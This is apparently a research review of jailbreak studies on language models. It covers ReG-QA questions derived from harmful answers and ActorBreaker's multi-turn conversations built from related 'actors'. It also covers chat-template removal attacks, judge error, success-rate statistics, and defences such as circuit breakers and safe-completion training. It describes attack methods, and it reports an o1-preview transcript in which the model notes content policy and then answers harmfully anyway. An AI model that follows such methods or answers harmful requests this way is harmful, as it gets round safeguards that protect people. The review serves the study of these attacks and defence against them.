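| At least 10 | 68% | 38% |
| At least 100 | 8% | 6% |

All three rows describe the same replies. There were 100 seeds, so each percentage is also a count of seeds. In the ReG-QA column, 11 seeds had no working question, 21 had one to nine, 60 had 10 to 99, and eight had 100 or more.

On average, 36 derived questions per seed worked, or 3.6%. The published summary of a talk by Addepalli (2025), *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, wrongly states that GPT-4o complied with over 90% of reworded requests. The figure of about 90% is the share of seeds with at least one working question.

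The gap between 3.6% and 89% is mostly arithmetic. If each question about a seed works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula to argue against comparing an at-least-one rate with a single-attempt rate. With 1,000 questions, a p of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and a p of 0.5% gives more than 99%, even though a few dozen tests would probably miss a failure that rare.

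The mean also doesn't show how much the seeds vary. If every seed had the same 3.6% rate, nearly all of them would have between about 20 and 55 working questions, and none would have zero or as many as 100. The standard deviation would be about 6, but the reported one is 43.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such differences by drawing each request's success probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of successes then follows a beta-binomial distribution. Fitting one to GPT-4o's mean and standard deviation predicts success rates of about 93%, 67% and 9% at the three thresholds, close to the actual 89%, 68% and 8%. The fitted curve is highest near zero and has a long tail, which means that refusal is reliable on many seeds but fails often on a few. The eight seeds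 with the most working questions supplied at least 800 of the roughly 3,600, while the 32 most resistant seeds supplied at most 189 in total.

Other attacks can produce an even more uneven pattern. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 draws. A single beta curve could not fit those results.

Some of the differences between seeds in the ReG-QA results may come from the method. Each seed's 1,000 questions were generated from only about 26 distinct answers on average, so they are far from 1,000 independent attempts. The number of distinct answers also varied widely between seeds, so a low count for a seed could mean either that GPT-4o is robust on that topic or that the questions were repetitive.

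More paraphrases than ReG-QA questions worked on GPT-3.5 (an average of 264 per seed, against 123) and on two older Mistral models. These three models already gave harmful replies to between 11% and 35% of the plain seeds, so a close rewording often worked too. ReG-QA's advantage is clearest on GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B, which gave harmful replies to none of the seeds. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have trained on these seeds or similar ones. If so, their training covered the seed and most paraphrases but fewer of the questions further from the seed, as the coverage explanation predicts.

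The paper's results for GPT-3.5 are not all consistent, though. In one figure, 3.3 of every 100 ReG-QA questions work, compared with 1.6 of every 100 paraphrases. In the temperature-zero results, the rates are about 12 per 100 for ReG-QA and 26 for paraphrases. Different test settings could explain why the rates in the figure are lower, but it is hard to see why they would reverse the order.

### What the judge counted

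GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. On JailbreakBench's 300 human-labelled examples, its labels matched the human majority 85% of the time, and it labelled 10.5% of the safe replies as unsafe. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that language-model judges tend to label safe replies as unsafe.

Such errors matter more when a seed needs only one success in 1,000 questions to count. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe replies at random would give almost every seed a success. The error rate on GPT-4o's replies must have been far below 10.5%, because the judge flagged only 3.6% of them and flagged none of the replies to the 1,000 questions for each of 11 seeds. But a few errors could still account for some of the 21 seeds with one to nine working questions. The 68% figure, which requires at least ten, is therefore more reliable than the 89%.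 Asking each question four times, as in the main comparison, screens out one-off replies from the target but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A bigger problem is that the judge compared each reply only with the derived question, not with the seed, and a derived question can be a request for less. In one example, the seed is a request for a harmful program, while the derived question that worked is only about the conditions such a program would have to handle. Several other derived questions are about how some kind of misconduct works in general. A reply to such a question can be harmful without providing what the seed requested. The judge was told to mark a reply safe if the question itself was harmless, so wholly innocent questions should not have counted. The study did not measure how much of the original intent survives, which is part of the jailbreak tax.

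The embedding limit does not settle the matter either, because a prompt can lie close to the seed in embedding space and still mean something quite different. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge this, although they raise it as a risk with deliberate attackers. Their own method never uses the embedding model, so it isn't designed to exploit that weakness.

The ReG-QA study also measured how the success rate on GPT-3.5 changes when questions have to stay closer to the seed. The rate fell as the required similarity rose, but it was still close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Above 0.7, ReG-QA did much better than paraphrasing. This is decent evidence that not all the successes come from questions that drifted off the subject.

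The success rate could fall simply because raising the required similarity removes questions from each seed's set, leaving fewer chances for a success. If one working question is enough for a seed to count as a success, the rate can only fall or stay level as the requirement rises, even if refusal is no stronger near the seed. To show that refusal weakens with distance, one would need the share of individual questions that work at each distance.

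### Does refusal follow surface features?

Addepalli and colleagues infer that safety mechanisms may rely too much on a prompt's surface features and too little on its intent. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Broomfield and colleagues pointed out a similar failure, in which safety does not carry over between prompts that mean the same thing, but their diagnosis was qualitative.

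Addepalli and colleagues explain why ReG-QA works by picturing a safety-trained model as a filter in front of an unaligned model. During safety training, the filter learns to associate certain words in harmful questions with refusal. A paraphrase probably contains similar words, so the filter still catches it. A derived question includes details from harmful answers, which make it unlike the questions the filter was trained on.

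This explains why the filter might be unreliable there, but not why it would err towards answering. Extra details from a harmful answer could just as easily make a question look more dangerous. The study also didn't test questions that add the details but are otherwise as blunt as the seed, so it can't separate the effect of the details from the effect of softer or vaguer phrasing.

In the paper, only about 2% of paraphrases and 4% of derived questions worked on GPT-4o. Far more would have worked if the model had merely memorised the wording of the seed questions. Addepalli said in her talk that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely".

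A cleaner test changes one word and leaves the rest of the request alone. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They found the word that contributed most to refusal and replaced it with a synonym that had no association with harm. This cut refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points. On harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, a similar swap cut refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had little effect on refusal changed the rate for these harmless prompts by at most 2 points.

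So wording affects refusal even when the request stays the same. However, the harmfulness of the replies to harmful prompts rose by at most 4 points, so many of the lost refusals evidently did not turn into harmful answers. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, no harmless-sounding synonym existed because the word in question named the harm. In those cases it makes little sense to separate the request's wording from its meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested no closed models, and they used language models rather than people to check that each synonym preserved the meaning.

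Golchin and Wetter (2026) report much larger effects in *Intent Laundering*. They argue that standard test sets are full of openly incriminating language that real attackers would avoid, and that models refuse largely because of it. When they removed this language, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. Unlike the ReG-QA judge, theirs assessed each reply against the intent of the original request. To count as a success, a reply also had to be practically useful.

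But the rewritten requests in that study differed in setting as well as vocabulary, so the rise does not measure the effect of wording alone. GPT-5.1 also did both the rewriting and the judging. The finding about test sets is still relevant to ReG-QA, because JailbreakBench takes some of its behaviours from AdvBench and HarmBench. If the seeds are unusually blunt, a perfect refusal rate on them is weak evidence of how models handle less blunt requests, and some of the gap between seeds and derived questions comes from the choice of seeds.

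Both studies tested GPT-4o. On a single attempt, a rewrite that deliberately hid the harmful language of an AdvBench request succeeded 81% of the time, while a ReG-QA question succeeded 3.6% of the time. The studies used different seeds and judges, so the ratio is only rough, but undirected questions still succeeded far less often than deliberate concealment.

Some evidence also suggests that refusal depends on more than style. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to change the reason that Gemma 2 9B gives when it refuses. Some rewritings of harmful prompts had no effect, and the paper conjectures that once the model recognises a request as harmful, it gives a safety refusal however the request is phrased. This is compatible with the other results if wording mainly affects whether the model recognises the harm. In that case, the ReG-QA questions that worked are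 ones that GPT-4o did not recognise as harmful or treated as mild enough to answer.

### Safe answers, unsafe questions

In ReG-QA, GPT-4o wrote the derived questions even though it had refused every plain seed question. Given a harmful answer, it wrote questions that would elicit that answer, and some of them worked on GPT-4o itself. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training on answering questions does not carry over to writing questions from answers. They compare this to the "reversal curse", the finding by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

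The comparison suggests that safety training failed to generalise, but a simpler possible explanation is that developers never intended models to refuse to write questions about harmful texts. Writing such a question usually does much less damage than writing the text itself, and teachers and content moderators have legitimate reasons to do it. The study doesn't test whether GPT-4o would refuse to write these questions if its training had included a few examples of such refusals, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

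Models that generate text backwards provide a little more evidence. Addepalli reports that one such model, trained entirely in reverse token order, also yielded natural jailbreaks when it took a response and produced a query that could have led to it. *LEDOM* (2025), which presents a large reverse language model, warns that such models may bypass safety mechanisms built for left-to-right generation. It adds that nobody has thoroughly studied how to align them, so their behaviour may reflect missing safety training more than safety training that failed to carry over.

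ReG-QA does not depend on this asymmetry. A model without safety training can also write the questions, and success rates on Gemma 2 9B were similar when one did. Teaching chat models to refuse to write these questions would therefore make ReG-QA less convenient, but it would not close the gap in safety training that they expose.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated ReG-QA directly on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, by Golchin and Wetter, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 5.1. On AdvBench, the first rewrite raised attack success from 1.9% to 82.6% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.5% to 87.0% on GLM 5.1. These models still had large coverage gaps, but the rewrites deliberately hid the harm, so the results don't show how often an ordinary question would fall into one.

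Maple and colleagues report that known single-turn jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies across eight open-weight systems from 11.1% to 18.7%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. These figures are averages over individual prompts, so the comparable ReG-QA figure is GPT-4o's 3.6%, not its 89%. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, keeps the exact set of attacks secret.

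Repeating the ReG-QA study today would also measure something slightly different. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three places where a modern service can stop a harmful exchange: a classifier that screens the request, the model's own refusal, and a filter on the finished reply. The six models it tested refused between 70% and 96% of JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests in their own words, and in some cases the classifier blocked the request before the model could reply. On a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the classifier blocked 74% of the requests that Claude Opus 5 appeared to refuse. A low success rate for ReG-QA on such a service could mean that safety training now generalises better, or only that a separate classifier blocked requests the model would have answered.

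## Harmless-looking conversations: the ActorBreaker study

Each ReG-QA question had to work on its own. In a conversation, an attacker can spread a request over several messages, because the model's reply depends on everything that came before it. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) built ActorBreaker, an automated attack that needs only black-box access, to test how far a series of harmless-looking questions can lead a model towards content it would refuse to give if asked directly. The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology.

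### Malicious and natural shift

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a prompt can differ from the requests in safety training. In a malicious shift, the attacker starts with a harmful request and disguises it, for instance with a cipher, a role-play scenario or an optimised suffix. In a natural shift, the prompt is a benign question about something related to the harmful subject, such as the life of a notorious bomber, and similar questions appear in ordinary pretraining text. The model has learned from the web how that person is connected with bombs, but its safety training probably contained few refusals of biographical questions.

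This is close to what Addepalli and colleagues meant by natural prompts, but ActorBreaker, unlike ReG-QA, is a deliberate attack. An attacker model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) is given the harmful goal and writes the conversation to reach it. An ordinary user might ask any one of the questions, but would not ask the whole sequence. The full method also adapts the questions to the target's replies, so the conversations are natural only in a loose sense.

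The evidence that ActorBreaker's messages are natural is also indirect. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, rated them much less likely to be unsafe than the plain harmful requests, but this rating measures how harmful a message looks, not how likely anyone is to write it.

### People and things connected with a harm

To find related subjects, Ren and colleagues borrow from actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and others developed in Paris in the 1980s. Its central idea is that everything social exists in shifting networks of relationships, and that objects, texts and ideas can be actors in these networks as well as people. In his study of scallop fishing, for example, Callon treated the scallops as actors.

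For each harmful request, ActorBreaker uses a language model to list actors connected with the subject. These include books, media and social movements as well as people, and they fall into six categories, ranging from the creation of harmful content to its regulation. Each actor's connection to the harmful subject is a possible starting point for a conversation.

Ren and colleagues use Latour's theory fairly loosely, mainly as a reminder to look beyond people. Latour's networks have no fixed shape, and he presented the theory as a way of describing relationships, not as a classification. Ren and colleagues use a tree with the harmful request at the root, the six categories below it and named actors at the ends, with no links between actors.

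The ActorBreaker study tested whether the actor categories help. With three actors from a single category, success ranged from 32% to 72%, depending on the category and the target model. With all six categories together, it reached 80% on GPT-4o and 90% on Llama-3-70B. But each added category brought three more actors, and so more attempts, and the study did not compare this with an equal number of attempts from one category. The categories also often fail on the same requests. If their failures were independent, the six together would have succeeded on about 97% of requests to GPT-4o, not 80%.

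### Why no single message gives the attack away

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a conversational attack that predates ActorBreaker. Crescendo opens with a general question and escalates gradually by referring back to the model's own replies. The three Microsoft researchers reported high success rates on every system they tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama models. Ren and colleagues class Crescendo as a malicious shift because it relies on a fixed strategy and examples written by people.

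Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. A filter that reads only qₜ misses whatever meaning comes from Hₜ₋₁. A follow-up question may contain just a pronoun where the dangerous subject would be, and then no classifier could recognise the request from that message alone. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of harmful conversations, provides some direct evidence. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which look benign individually became effective jailbreaks in sequence, and that success rose with the number of turns.

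The model processes the whole conversation, so the limits of a filter do not explain why it answers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the internal states of Llama-3-8B. They trained a small classifier on those states to tell harmful replies from benign ones in single-turn exchanges, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then took the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations and, without changing the replies' wording, varied how many of the earlier turns they included in the model's context. As they included more turns, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when they added the second-to-last turn.

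So the model can represent the same reply as harmful in isolation but benign in context. Results were nearly identical when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so the division into turns hardly mattered. However, the evidence is limited to five conversations on one small model. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so some of the drop may have occurred because it handles long inputs poorly.

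Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of the model with circuit breakers, a form of safety training that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, although the researchers found that the scores, which language models assigned, did not always match their definition of success.

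### Results on HarmBench

Ren and colleagues tested ActorBreaker on six models with requests from HarmBench. They compared it with ten other attacks, including GCG, which searches for nonsense suffixes, and ReNeLLM, which uses nested prompts in a single turn.

| Target model | GCG | ReNeLLM | Crescendo | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 69.5% | 62.0% | 84.5% |
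| o1-preview | 0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 55.0% | 38.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 17.0% | 24.5% | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Average | 20.5% | 50.8% | 49.3% | 77.7% |

The text of the paper gives Crescendo's average as 45.0%, but the six figures in the table average 49.3%.

The most striking result is for o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. ActorBreaker reached a 60% success rate against it, while no other attack in the comparison got above 14%. In a transcript that Ren and colleagues print, the model's reasoning refers to OpenAI's content policies and then sets out how to answer anyway.

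ActorBreaker also needed fewer messages than two other multi-turn attacks. Across five of the models, it sent an average of 8.7 per request, compared with 11.8 for Crescendo and 20.4 for Chain of Attack. Its prompts varied more from one attempt to the next, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the range of actors.

GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. To check these scores, Ren and colleagues had ten people label each reply in a sample and took the majority label. The human labels gave success rates of 88% on GPT-4o, 80% on Llama-3-8B and 70% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the judge's scores gave 82%, 74% and 74%. The totals are close, but that does not show that the people and the judge agreed on individual replies. Other judges would have given very different rates on the same GPT-4o sample, with Llama Guard 2 at 60% and OpenAI's moderation tool at 94%.

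The headline rates also count a request as a success if any one of up to three conversations succeeds, each from a different actor. If the attempts on each request are independent, an average of 77.7% over three tries could mean that a single conversation succeeds as little as 39% of the time.

Success rose with the maximum number of questions in a conversation.

| Target model | Two | Three | Four | Five |
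|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.5% | 53.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 74.0% | 79.0% | 84.5% | 85.5% |

Ren and colleagues think that longer conversations give the attacker more paths to try. ActorBreaker also stops as soon as any reply scores a 5, so some of the rise may come from longer conversations having more chances to produce one. As the first column shows, two questions were enough for most requests to the Llama models and half of those to GPT-4o, so a long build-up isn't essential to the attack, at least on these models.

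### Conversations that work on models they were not written for

Most of ActorBreaker's success does not depend on adapting to the target. When Ren and colleagues wrote the conversations in advance and sent them unchanged, the average success rate over five models was 72.7%. With adaptation it was 81.2%. (These averages leave out o1-preview, so the second is higher than the 77.7% in the main results.)

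Ren and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models on similar web text, which teaches the models similar associations between a harmful subject and the people and things connected to it. The models also tend to give similar answers to similar questions, so an attacker model can predict roughly how a conversation with another model will go.

The losses from switching off adaptation fit this account. They were 4 points on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, about 11 on the two Llama models and 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An OpenAI model wrote the conversations, and they needed the least adjustment on OpenAI models, whose training data is presumably the most similar to that of the model that wrote them. With only five target models, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

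Shared pretraining data can explain why all these models can answer the questions, but not why none of them reliably refuses. Their safety training must have similar gaps too. Ren and colleagues note that existing safety datasets consist mainly of single questions and answers, which would leave much the same gap in any model trained on them. It may also be that any helpful model should answer most of the questions, in which case the attack would be expected to transfer until the last turn or two. If so, changing the pretraining data would do little, and developers would have to fix the problem in safety training.

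### Lower rates in later tests

Other groups have since tested the method, often under the name ActorAttack, which its public code still uses. They report much lower success rates than the original study. *MUSE* (2025), which introduces a rival attack, reports that ActorAttack's success rate on HarmBench was 19.5% on GPT-4o, 14% on Llama-3-8B and 1% on Claude 3.5.

Part of the explanation is that the studies count successes differently. *SEMA* (2026) points out that the original rates allow three attempts per request and that its own judges are stricter than the GPT-based one in ActorAttack. It also found that the conversations wander from the original request ("intent drift"). This is a form of the jailbreak tax.

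Zhang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, testing five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They ran each attack first with its original settings and then with the same limits as the others: at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. In the strictest condition, a reply counted as a success only if three different judges all rated it as one.

| Target model | ActorBreaker, original settings | ActorBreaker, equal limits | ActorBreaker, equal limits and three judges | Crescendo, equal limits and three judges |
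|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% | 45.9% |

The order of the two attacks is reversed. Crescendo barely depends on a large budget, but ActorBreaker loses at least half of its successes on every model. The limits are arguably unfair to ActorBreaker, because the ban on fresh starts prevents it from trying more than one actor, which is much of the point of the method. But even with the original settings, Crescendo did better on three of the four models when all three judges had to agree. ActorBreaker was ahead only on GPT-5, by 25.8% to 19.0%.

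The claim that natural shift is a more powerful attack than deliberate escalation therefore looks weak. The stricter tests still support the narrower claim that models often give harmful detail at the end of a conversation made of harmless-looking questions. Later models have superseded GPT-5, the newest model in this comparison.

### Training on whole conversations

Ren and colleagues then built a multi-turn safety dataset to try to close this gap. They started from 600 harmful instructions, screened to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and collected ActorBreaker conversations in which another model had given harmful answers. A judge model found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers put a refusal there. They kept the earlier, harmless exchanges, so the examples train a model to answer those and refuse when its reply would be harmful. The dataset has 1,680 examples,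 which they mixed with about twice as much ordinary instruction data.

They compared several defences on Llama-3-8B.

| Defence | ActorBreaker succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Rephrasing the prompts | 54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the multi-turn data | 32% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 28% |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data | 16.5% |

Rephrasing helped much less than it had against GCG. On GPT-4o, it cut ActorBreaker's success only from 84.5% to 80%.

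Training circuit breakers on conversations instead of single-turn data reduced the number of successful attacks by about two fifths, which is good evidence that the coverage of the training data matters. The training method also mattered, since circuit breakers trained without conversations did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on 1,680 of them. This is more encouraging than what Bullwinkel and colleagues found with Crescendo, although the two studies used different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts.

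Fine-tuning made the model less useful. Ren and colleagues measured this with standard tests of mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of ten).

| Safety examples | ActorBreaker succeeds | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 | 6.1 |
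| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 6.0 |

The first 500 examples brought nearly all of the safety gain. The next 1,180 cut the attack's success by only two more points, while the losses in mathematics and programming roughly doubled. General knowledge was unaffected. The table covers only ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not show how much the best defence, circuit breakers with multi-turn data, reduced usefulness. None of the four tests measures over-refusal, which is the obvious risk when a model learns to break off conversations that began harmlessly.

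The training conversations and the test attack came from the same method, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the protection carries over to other attacks. *X-Teaming* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a different multi-turn attack. The attack succeeded 80.5% of the time on a model without multi-turn safety data, 49.1% after training on the ActorBreaker dataset and 22.6% after training on *X-Teaming*'s own larger dataset. The ActorBreaker data therefore helped against an unfamiliar attack, but far less than against the attack used to generate it. Training against a different attack can also protect well against ActorAttack. *MTSA* (2025) trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, in three rounds against its own automated attacker, and ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%.

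Newer methods are more effective but still increase over-refusal. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before writing each reply. One version raised the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, but over-refusal rose from 30% to 54.4% on one test. Conversations written by human attackers were also much harder to resist than automated ones. Training raised the share of safe replies to these conversations from 38% to only 58.5%.

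### Refusal, or judging what an answer adds up to?

A model may not need to refuse the questions in an ActorBreaker conversation. Most of them have legitimate uses. Students and journalists ask about the history of crimes, for example, and a model that refused all such questions could not help them with this work.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for evaluating multi-turn attacks, uses a scale that distinguishes two of the situations a model can face. In the first, the conversation has taken a harmful direction, but the model can still answer the latest question normally without causing harm. In the second, a natural answer to the latest question would itself be harmful. Refusing in the first situation stops an attacker early, but it also denies answers to innocent users whose conversations take a similar turn. In the training data from Ren and colleagues, the refusal comes in the second situation.

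ActorBreaker's successes all belong to the second case, if the judge is right. A single reply has to score 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, so a collection of harmless answers does not count. In principle, the model could avoid the failure by checking its answer before giving it, however it judges the question. Evidence from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests that it may not do so because, in context, the harmful reply no longer looks harmful to it. This is mostly a failure of judgement. The o1-preview transcript is an exception that shows a failure to refuse, because the model identified the harmful intent in its reasoning and answered anyway.

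OpenAI has moved its training in this direction. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent is brittle when that intent is unclear. They show that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, answered a technical question in full and then refused a slightly more suspicious wording of it, although both asked for the same information. Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards a reply by

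r = h · s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A harmful reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a flat refusal earns little. The best policy is to give as much help as the safety rules allow, perhaps a general overview without working details.

In a controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did, while replies to openly malicious requests were about equally safe under both methods. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, ActorBreaker succeeded roughly half as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o.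 The two models differ in many other ways, so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone.

Rewarding a safe final reply still leaves a harder problem, in which no reply is harmful and the attacker assembles the harm from several. *THRD* (2026), a proposed defence, makes the related point that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation, and it therefore tracks the direction of the whole conversation. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, suggest measuring what the attacker learns instead of classifying each reply. Let a* be the correct answer to a forbidden question q, and h the information the attacker has gathered. The leakage is

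p(a* | h, q) · log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

where p is the attacker's confidence in the answer, before the conversations in the denominator and after them elsewhere. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 100 times as large as when it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. The first attacker now more or less knows the answer and the second still doesn't.

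By this measure, a model can refuse every harmful question and still leak a great deal. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must also make the model less useful, because honest users need some of the same facts. To guarantee such a limit, a developer would also have to know what the attacker already knew and link questions asked in separate conversations, perhaps from separate accounts, so judging single answers better would not be enough.

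## Leaving the chat format: semantic coherence inducement

In April 2025, Lian and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong and Xi'an, published an attack they named semantic coherence inducement under distributional shifts. Unlike ReG-QA and ActorBreaker, which change what the user asks, it keeps the harmful request and changes the form in which it reaches the model. They reported that the attack worked on 98% of requests on average across 23 open-weight models, and they presented a mathematical theory that such failures are inherent in any safety training added after pretraining. The weakness they exploited is real, and other groups have measured it. But the theory doesn't show that the weakness is unavoidable, and the 98% figure is hard to interpret.

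### Two changes to the input

Safety training normally uses the chat template. The model can still understand a request without the template's markers as ordinary text, but the request no longer looks like the examples used to train the model to refuse. This difference is the distributional shift in the method's name. Lian and colleagues treat removing the template as the main case but also mention other changes of format and context.

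Lian and colleagues found that leaving the chat format often makes a model's replies incoherent, so they also keep the altered prompt fluent. They count text as coherent when the target model assigns it high probability. The search ends when a judge model labels a reply harmful or the allowed attempts run out.

They write the aim as a constrained optimisation:

x* = argmax P_align(y_harmful | x), over x ∉ X_align, subject to Coherence(x) > τ

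X_align is the aligned region, the set of inputs in the form that safety training used. P_align is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to a reply, and τ is the lowest acceptable coherence. The attacker wants the fluent prompt outside the aligned region that is most likely to produce harmful content.

The actual search is more modest. Harmful content is not one particular text, so an attacker cannot compute its probability in the way that GCG computes the probability of a chosen opening. The search simply stops at the first reply that the judge accepts. The coherence condition also applies only to the prompt, although incoherent replies were the reason for adding it. (The same group later built an attack that optimises a prompt for meaning and fluency.)

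The method uses no gradients, but it needs the model's token probabilities and control of the raw text that enters the model, which is more than grey-box access usually includes.

### The theory of "ethical drift"

Lian and colleagues use the term "ethical drift" for a gradual loss of safety as inputs move away from the aligned region, until the model behaves as it did after pretraining. Their argument that this must happen starts from a general description of safety training:

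θ_align = argmin [ L_align(θ) + γ R(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The alignment loss L_align falls as the model's replies get closer to the desired ones. The regularisation term R, scaled by γ, rises as the model moves away from its pretrained state. Several common training methods fit this description, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This part is uncontroversial, and Wei and colleagues had already pointed to the tension between these two goals in 2023.

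The next claim is about coverage:

supp(D_align) ⊆ X_align ⊊ supp(D_pre)

The support of a distribution, written supp, is the set of inputs with probability above zero. Lian and colleagues claim that the support of the safety data D_align lies inside an aligned region, X_align, which is only part of what the pretraining data D_pre covers. The proof is short because they define the rest of the pretraining region as everything outside X_align. The claim is reasonable but weak, since every model trained on a finite sample meets inputs outside that sample, and training is useful only because models often handle those inputs well. The claim shows only where the safety data ends, while mismatched generalisation, the explanation from Wei and colleagues, is about where refusal stops carrying over.

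To get from data to behaviour, Lian and colleagues use a lemma about gradients:

‖∇L_align‖ ≤ ε √P_pre(X_align)

The gradient ∇L_align is the direction and strength with which safety training pushes the weights. The left side is the gradient's average size over the pretraining distribution, ε is a cap on its size, and P_pre(X_align) is the share of the pretraining distribution that lies in the aligned region. If that share were 0.1%, the bound would be about 3% of ε. Lian and colleagues conclude that the push from safety training vanishes for inputs outside the aligned region, while the pull back towards the pretrained model persists.

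That conclusion does not follow. Training computes a single gradient vector from the safety examples and applies it to weights that the model uses for every input, so the gradient has no separate value for each prompt. The proof nevertheless assigns one to each prompt, sets it to zero outside the aligned region and takes the average. This only restates the premise that no safety example came from outside the region. It does not show how the changed weights affect replies to other prompts, and the effect can be large. For example, refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another. Gradients also play no part after training, when the weights are fixed. Lian and colleagues define a ratio η(x) that is supposed to track the loss of safety as an input x moves away from the aligned region, but x does not appear in its formula.

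The lemma then supports the central result, a formula with two branches. For inputs inside the aligned region,

P_align(y | x) = P_pre(y | x) · exp( A(x, y) − γD(x, y) ) / Z(x)

and for all other inputs,

P_align(y | x) = P_pre(y | x) · exp( −γD(x, y) )

P_pre is the pretrained model's probability for reply y. The alignment term A is high for safe replies and low for harmful ones, D penalises departures from the pretrained model, and Z(x) is a normalising factor that makes the probabilities of all replies sum to 1. The first branch is a well-known solution to this kind of optimisation problem. The second branch is the same expression without A or a normalising factor.

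Without that factor, the second branch is generally not a probability distribution. Suppose a pretrained model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, and γD is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The formula yields 0.5 and 0.18, which add to 0.68 instead of 1. Lian and colleagues derive the correct factor in their appendix, then set it to 1 as an approximation. The mistake is easy to fix. Dividing both values by 0.68 gives 0.73 and 0.27, and the corrected formula would support their argument equally well.

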